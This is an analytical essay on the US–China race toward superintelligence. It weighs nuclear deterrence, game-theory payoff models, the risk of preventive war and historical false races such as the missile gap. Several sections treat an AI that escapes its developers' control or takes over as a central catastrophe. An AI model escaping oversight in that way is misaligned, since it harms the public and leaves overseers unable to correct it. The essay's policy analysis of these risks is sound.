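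The comparison with industry contracts is imperfect. The government was the only customer for an atomic bomb or a Moon landing, and everyone could tell when the contractors had succeeded. AI companies already have customers and investors. Pruet and colleagues put private American investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, compared with about $140 billion for the Pentagon's entire research and development budget in 2025. A government AI programme might therefore add less money than the programmes of the 1940s and 1960s did, and matter more for security and priority access to equipment.

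Spies at Los Alamos helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949, which supports Aschenbrenner's demand that AI companies protect their secrets much better. But as Mateusz notes, winning the race also had a drawback, because the American success led the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal.

The history of nuclear diplomacy does not fit Aschenbrenner's plan well. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, and the two rivals drafted it together. The treaty shows that rivals can agree to keep a weapon from others, but it is poor evidence that the loser of a race will accept the winner's terms.

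### Could superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made the United States or China many times richer, the other's nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. To overcome this deterrent, a state would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them.

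An attack on the weapons would have to go almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. Even if the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives to destroy a city. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chance of success.

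The chances might not be independent, because a hacker who broke into the defender's command system could disable many launchers at once. Fearon proposes disconnecting such systems more thoroughly from outside networks. The defender could also deploy decoys or keep submarines in large lakes, where enemy ships can't reach them. Against a missile shield, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

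Those who think the winner would gain a decisive advantage reply that AI would improve the attacker's tools faster than a rival could adapt. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging nuclear forces, and robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pruet and colleagues give a more careful example. If AI sped up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030, the decade to 2040 would bring a century of progress. By the time the last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines entered service, detection would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life.

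This is a serious answer, because submarines take many years to replace. But the attacker would also need time to turn its discoveries into factories, weapons and trained forces, and it would need to be nearly certain of success, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. Fearon's argument is therefore the stronger one for a lead of months. It is much harder to be confident in it for a lead of several years and an industrial boom on only one side. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could tempt the state that is behind to attack first.

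Fearon thinks that losing could still be harmful. AI could weaken today's nuclear forces enough to set off an expensive arms race. It might also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan.

### What the argument rests on

The premises about a decisive prize and a hostile winner carry most of the argument. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the United States can race or hold back, with these chances of two disasters:

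| | A hostile state wins | The winner loses control of its AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States races** | 10% | 15% |
| **The United States holds back** | 40% | 5% |

Suppose racing carries a 15% chance of losing control of the AI and a 10% chance of a hostile state winning, while holding back carries chances of 5% and 40%. If either outcome does 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 25 from racing and 45 from holding back, so racing is clearly better. But suppose nuclear deterrence would still protect the loser's territory and government, so that a hostile victory does only 25 units of harm. The expected harm is then 17.5 from racing and 15 from holding back. With these chances, racing is better only if a hostile victory is more than a third as bad as losing control.

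The argument depends on the probabilities as well as on how bad each outcome would be. The 40% figure is too high if China is not really racing, and the 15% figure is too low if haste makes AI much more dangerous. The United States might also win the race without gaining a decisive advantage. Mateusz thinks this would probably lead to a long armed standoff like the Cold War, which could leave both sides worse off than if they had never raced.

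### Speed as a source of stability

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that does not depend on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. In her chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or how they intend to use it. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misjudged each other in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period. AGI could then help governments avoid wars that neither side wants by forecasting, for example, how a rival would respond to a blockade.

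A shorter period is safer only if hurrying does not make each year more dangerous. If the chance of a war through miscalculation is 1% a year, ten years of uncertainty carry a total risk of almost 10%. Cutting the period to five years would halve the risk, but if the rush also doubled the yearly chance to 2%, the total would again be almost 10%.

Kreps also assumes that governments can judge roughly how far their rivals have got from test results and the scale of their computing. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The editors of the collection ask whether competition would make such openness less likely. A state that hoped for a decisive advantage would have the most reason to hide its progress. Her argument therefore supports a fast and visible route to AGI rather than an American victory. If China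 could see that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might be more frightened than when it was uncertain.

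## The case that racing is self-defeating

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive, and argue that a race to build it would then be too dangerous even for the likely winner. They start from the premise that if superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent, every nuclear power would have a strong reason to stop a rival from building it.

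Katzke and Futerman think the case for an all-out race needs two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about survival. If either is false, there is little reason to race. If both are true, they expect a race to bring a serious risk of war, of losing control of the AI, and of a few people gaining unchecked power. Their argument does not count against keeping a general technological lead over China, which they treat as a separate policy.

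### Where the dangers come from

A state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this risk and find a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but one that large would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety. Successful spying might also reassure China, but only by wiping out the American lead.

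The point about rivals who don't understand is incomplete. A government might race precisely because its rival doesn't yet understand, hoping to finish before that changes.

The argument about control is that an AI able to defeat any army could do extreme harm to its own country if it escaped control, and that it would also be more likely to escape. For a lead to become decisive before rivals caught up or intervened, AI would probably have to improve very quickly, and methods that controlled one model might fail on a far more capable successor. The claim that escape is more likely is weaker if a country pulls ahead slowly because it has more computing power. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see that coming and intervene early, which brings back the danger of war.

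A race would favour speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in who controlled a superintelligence that could overpower the country that built it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five possible catastrophes: AI takes over, people misuse AI that obeys them, a rival starts a preventive war, a series of disruptions ends in collapse, or people gradually hand power to AI without deciding to. Getting AI to do what its developers intend would prevent a takeover, but not by itself the other four. For example, China might still attack to stop a perfectly obedient American superintelligence.

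Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that haste weakens safety research. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Advocates of speed say that researchers need powerful models to study, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. But slower development would eventually produce the same models and leave more time to study each.

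In their 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, the same two philosophers group the dangers differently. A state that races might be overtaken, might provoke a war, or might lose control of what it builds. Rendall and colleagues consider the first two dangers familiar from earlier arms races and only the third new. They add that a country falling behind might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

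They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and then negotiate from strength. For the plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

These dangers matter for game theory because they lower the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman use the payoffs below, with A's payoff first. (Their own table makes sense only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

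| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma, and A does better by holding back whenever the chance that B will hold back is above one ninth. Because mutual restraint is so much better than a race in this example, inspections could miss a good deal and still give each side enough confidence to hold back. The numbers are only illustrative, though, and if the difference were smaller, each side would need more trust in the other.

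Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad and cares only about survival, it will build. But it would hold back if an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to 5%.

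Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing and reach a trust dilemma in steps. Each row gives one state's payoffs.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
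| Count the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the dangers does not change the best choice, because a state still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing against a restrained rival. Doubts about a decisive advantage only make racing and restraint equally good against that rival. The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, so this version of the argument depends on cooperation being possible and valuable, which Aschenbrenner denies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case. They lower the payoff only when both states race, but a state racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If that danger lowered the payoff from 4 to below 3, the game would be a trust dilemma without the last row's assumption about cooperation.

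They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between ordinary and accelerated development. Exactly one of them is certain to build AGI, so neither can prevent it. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement over whether racing is self-defeating is therefore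 mostly about how large the dangers are compared with the gains from being first.

### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the dangers would have to be to make racing self-defeating. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. *C* can be greater than 1 because extinction might be much worse than victory is good.

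A winner that paused has no risk of losing control, while a winner that raced has a 15% risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also makes a state faster. Who wins also depends on the capability gap between the states, which can be zero or any positive number, and on technological uncertainty, written σ. When σ is high, a lead or extra speed has less effect on the odds of winning.

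Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. Racing against a state that pauses is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). With *C* at 5, the formulas give these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
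| **A races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

This is a trust dilemma, and A should pause if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will pause. If *C* were 2, A would need to be 79% sure that B will pause.

With the same settings, the states' incentives depend on *C*, the harm from losing control. Both race if *C* is below about 1.6, they face a trust dilemma from there up to about 8.9, and above that each pauses regardless of what the other does. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that *W* is 0.7, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If *W* stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a smaller advantage.

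A clear lead can produce a less stable result. With a capability gap of 0.2 and σ back at 0.1, the leader pauses and the laggard races when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is far enough ahead to win 62% of the time even while pausing, but the laggard has a realistic chance of winning only if it races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion.

In this model, two states that pause are still competing, and each has an even chance of a safe victory. A permanent ban would give neither state that chance. Even so, when *C* is 5, racing alone is worth only 0.08 on a scale where 0 means defeat and 1 means safe victory, and most governments would surely value the present balance of power more highly. The assumption that pausing removes all the risk is harder to defend, because nobody knows how long safety research would take.

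### How much danger the case needs

Hunter Ash, who opposes a slowdown, claimed in 2026 that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". A LessWrong post from that August, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, responds with a simpler game. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it does not. With a probability *q* of losing control, the expected value of building alone is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), this value is negative and the game is a trust dilemma.

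The threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

How bad losing is does affect how much trust each side needs. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing. When *q* is 12%, just above the threshold, each side must be 81% sure that the other will hold back. When *q* is 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. A fairly small danger can therefore make an agreement possible, but the agreement will be fragile.

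The game described by Roussel and colleagues leads to a similar result. If racing carries a 5% risk of losing control rather than 15%, mutual restraint becomes stable once *C* is above about 2.9. In their game, a less risky race is also slower. If the racer accepted only a 5% risk but kept the full gain in speed, *C* would have to be above about 6.8 for restraint to be stable.

The case therefore holds without a high probability of catastrophe, as long as leaders consider a catastrophe several times worse than victory is good. Some leaders may not see it that way. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between death and a very long life. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control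 to avoid falling behind.

### A rival who doubts the danger

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states consider losing control equally harmful. They leave cases where the states disagree to later work, but their formulas show why disagreement matters. Suppose the states are level again and A puts the harm at 5, while B puts it at only 1. If A pauses, B expects a payoff of 0.57 from racing and 0.50 from pausing. If A races, B expects 0.28 from racing and 0.06 from pausing. B therefore races whatever A does. A then expects −0.33 from racing and −0.43 from pausing, so it races too, even though it would much prefer that both paused.

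A government that doubts the danger can cause a race even when both states are rational. Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement once leaders on both sides recognise the danger, but that condition is hard to meet. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks, and they conclude that both will have an incentive to accelerate until their coordination is based on common knowledge of those risks.

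Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about AI, but the evidence is mixed. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and to the AI safety institutes several governments have since set up. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about controlling superintelligence. According to the LessWrong post, Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but it is hard for outsiders to know what he meant.

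A penalty could stop a state from racing when persuasion fails. In the example, B gains only 0.07 by racing while A pauses, so a guaranteed penalty slightly larger than that would make B pause too. If B saw no danger, the penalty would have to be about 0.32, nearly a third of the value of a safe victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. But the penalty would have to take effect before B won, because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore it.

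A worried state can also make its rival's AI safer without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping control. But sharing is also risky, since a rival might race harder if it expected its AI to obey.

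### Preventive attack between nuclear powers

The danger of war is the most disputed part of the case. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state to attack before a rival gets AGI. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2025), summarized their answer as saying that a race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Advisers who warn governments about what superintelligence could do might therefore also give them a reason to attack.

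Rendall and colleagues see several reasons for doubt. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over computers that appear harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds practical objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. There is also no obvious point at which to strike.

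But nuclear powers have taken great risks before. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept such a risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman suggest it might choose a cyberattack or a conventional strike, hoping to keep the war limited. They also cite an AI-race war game in which states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

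Suppose, for illustration, that a strike carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, which would do 100 units of harm, while domination by the rival would do 50. The strike must then prevent more than 10 units of expected harm to be worth the risk. If it has an 80% chance of stopping the rival's project, the government would need to think the project more than 25% likely to lead to domination. If it has only a 30% chance, that threshold rises to 67%. With hundreds of targets and poor intelligence, the 30% figure seems more realistic, so a deliberate attack looks unlikely while superintelligence remains theoretical. An attack would become more likely if a few sites mattered far more than the rest and one side saw the other pulling ahead.

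A crisis over Taiwan could be more dangerous. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make any confrontation over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a deterrence plan called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, so none would try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time for safety research and diplomacy. But the threat deters only a government that believes its rivals take superintelligence seriously enough to attack. If AI projects became too well defended for covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles. Better algorithms and chips would also eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that are the easiest targets.

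## The case that the rival may not be racing

A country that rushes to beat a rival runs the risks of a race even if the rival is not racing. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that American scientists and officials mistakenly raced rivals who were not racing twice within twenty years, first over the atomic bomb and then over long-range missiles. He relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and on *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s.

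### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939, the physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and urged him to support nuclear research. German scientists had been first to split uranium atoms, and Szilárd saw no reason to think Germany would lose its head start. If Hitler alone had atomic bombs, even briefly, he might conquer whatever he liked. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP.

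Germany never made a comparable effort, because Hitler decided against one in June 1942. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Belfield, citing the historian Adam Tooze, writes that Germany was short of raw materials and workers, and that other weapons needed them more urgently. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire.

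Roosevelt approved the American atomic bomb programme eight months before Hitler rejected a German one. The American belief that Germany was racing therefore became wrong only in mid-1942, after the programme had started, and the Americans had no good way of finding out. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German project to deter, and he resigned. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist who did, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why he was leaving. But a reader of Belfield's essay, citing Rotblat's own account, pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information and stayed.

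By then the war with Japan had given the bomb another use, and the scientists had spent years working on it. Belfield thinks it is probably harder to stop a sprint than to avoid starting one. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, 70 scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching Truman.

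Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. In peacetime the United States might not have paid for such a project, and Soviet spies would then have had no American designs to steal. He adds that talks on international control might have gone better if the first bomb had come after Stalin's death in 1953. This is guesswork, and physicists in several countries knew by 1940 that a bomb might be possible. Without the American project, the Soviet Union might have been the first to build one.

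### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). That November the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. A few hundred could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

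A secret intelligence estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning missiles out "like sausages", but in 1958 his government had decided against a large buildup. Ellsberg was even more struck by what this implied about Soviet aims. The years from 1959 to 1962 were the Soviet Union's only chance to build a missile force that could disarm the United States, and it had not tried. He stopped believing that it was set on conquering the world, as Hitler had been.

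Few people learned this at the time because officials, who had brushed aside doubts from the Army and Navy for years, classified the estimate above Top Secret. Belfield says it is still unclear whether John F. Kennedy believed in the missile gap or just found it a useful way to attack the Republicans. In October 1961, Kennedy's deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, revealed in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead, but the American buildup did not slow down. The speech came four days after Khrushchev withdrew an ultimatum over Berlin, and it looked like a deliberate humiliation. Belfield thinks it may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later.

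He also thinks the false alarm brought ICBMs forward by about five years, which is probably an overestimate. The United States had already flight-tested an Atlas missile, unsuccessfully, in June 1957, five months before the Gaither Report, so fear of the gap cannot have started the American programme. The fear more likely made the programme larger and faster.

### Sputnik

The Soviet lead in satellites, unlike the missile gap, was real. Dafoe recounts that Eisenhower's officials knew of Soviet progress before Sputnik and did not want a space race. That position became hard to defend after Sputnik went up on 4 October 1957, a second satellite carried the dog Laika into orbit on 3 November, and an American satellite launch failed on 6 December. In 1958 Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for more teaching of science and languages.

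Better intelligence might have prevented the missile gap scare, but it would not have helped here, because the pressure came from the public. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day President Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had held back American companies.

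Belfield adds the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American analysts credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever made 93. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in the 1970s. It assumed the United States was cheating on the treaty against biological weapons, and so built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although President Nixon had shut the American one down. These cases do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals.

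But governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. Some readers objected that Belfield had picked cases that suited his argument. He replied that he was offering a warning and had not tried to measure which error is more common. He does see reasons to expect overestimates, such as the money arms makers and armed services can gain when a rival seems frightening.

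### The claim that the AI race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the United States is repeating the error with AI. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that China is developing AI quickly but disputes that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case and adds that there is a race to AGI, mainly among American companies.

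Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, traces how the story spread. In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence and technology circles. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

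This history is a good reason to distrust the story, and it resembles the role of arms makers and armed services in earlier scares. But it does not show that the story is false, because people with something to sell are sometimes right. Companies can also profit from the opposite view. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls American export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

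*The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) makes a different argument against the idea of a race. Like Anthropic, Arbel and Tokson think the contest has no finish line, but they add that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader’s progress often helps its rivals advance too. When OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own.

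Arbel and Tokson admit that a few companies and countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. But they expect AI that improves itself to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, so that any lead would still be temporary. Their forecast about the technology is plausible, but it isn't evidence about China, which might be trying to win permanently even if no one can. A temporary lead can also matter a great deal if a country uses it to attack, as Anthropic's example of a model that finds software flaws shows.

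If new methods leak within months, Chinese companies can stay close to the frontier without a national sprint. The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore weak evidence that China is racing.

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl makes the more moderate claim that there will be no single winner. He thinks the United States and China are competing in several areas at once, including advanced models, computing power, technical standards and robots, and that a lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. He expects each country to end up ahead in some of them, an outcome he calls asymmetric bipolarity. He accepts that China is a serious competitor, and he worries that selling it advanced American chips will help it spread cheaper AI around the world.

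### Chinese plans

Much of what Beijing has published supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its main purpose is to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its goals five years from now.

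VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, also describes Chinese officials as focused on getting AI used throughout the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* contrasts Washington's debate over whether to review powerful models before release with China's interest in putting AI into production quickly. However, China's plan to spread AI may not work. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies.

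China's newest five-year plan, published in March 2026, calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, and Transformer treats the wording as cautious. Qian disagrees in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, arguing that the term probably does mean AGI here because the plan mentions general-purpose large models separately. But AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not committed to it.

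The idea has at least reached the top of the government. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping. Qian also finds that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research as part of the AI+ Initiative. Official documents may therefore understate how much of this research the state funds.

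*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the danger in such an authoritative publication. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

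The *Qiushi* article weakens one argument that China is not racing, which is that its leaders have never taken superintelligence seriously, but it does not show that they are racing. A government that starts to believe in an intelligence explosion might hurry to cause one first, or it might become more interested in an agreement. A few days later, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting gives little more detail.

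### Chinese laboratories

The heads of Chinese AI companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI to improve itself until it surpasses human intelligence. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit called AGI-Next. Senior figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent also spoke there, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. jacquesthibs reports that by November Zhipu was aiming for its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

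Some of this is advertising. Zhipu's chief executive, for example, gave one of his most ambitious interviews just before the company sold shares to the public. Many Chinese scientists also differ from their American counterparts in thinking that a machine must learn by acting in the physical world before it can match human intelligence. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, holds this view. Training robots in the real world is slow, so a Chinese effort of this kind might take much longer than one based on software alone.

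But Qian warns against relying on what the laboratories call their work. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, reported that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai described a system that had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither called its work recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI that builds better AI, though the work looks much like it. Chinese companies automate coding because it is useful, whatever they believe about AGI. They could therefore come close to the American companies' goal without the government deciding to race.

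### Money, chips and secrecy

An all-out government race should be expensive, and so far the visible spending is modest. Transformer puts the total that Zhipu has raised at about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. More importantly, Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power into one project. China has so much less computing power than the United States that it would probably have to combine chips from several companies to match the largest American projects.

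Those who think China is racing can point to larger sums. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI investment. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate from April 2025, the side that thinks China is racing argues that its leaders have been "all-in on AI for at least a decade". But general AI funding can go to factories, hospitals and chips as well as to AGI.

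Because chips are scarce, China's low spending on the largest models could mean either that it does not want to race or that it cannot. Qian suspects that the shortage has also shaped what Chinese scientists believe, because a theory in which robots matter more than computing power suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. American Affairs warns against assuming that China is merely settling for second best, since it may sincerely think that spreading AI matters more. A better test would be what China did with a large new supply of chips. If it used them mostly to serve customers and run factories, that would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. If it concentrated them in one or two huge training projects, that would be strong evidence against it.

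China's open release of AI models is better evidence that it is not seeking a decisive strategic advantage. A government that hoped to dominate the world with AI would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models, as Moonshot and DeepSeek do. Xi again praised open source at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratory leaders felt no government pressure to close their models. But it also mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on the export of advanced models. China has also reportedly told its leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. Both steps could mean that the government has begun to treat AI as a strategic asset, or only that it fears American pressure and spying.

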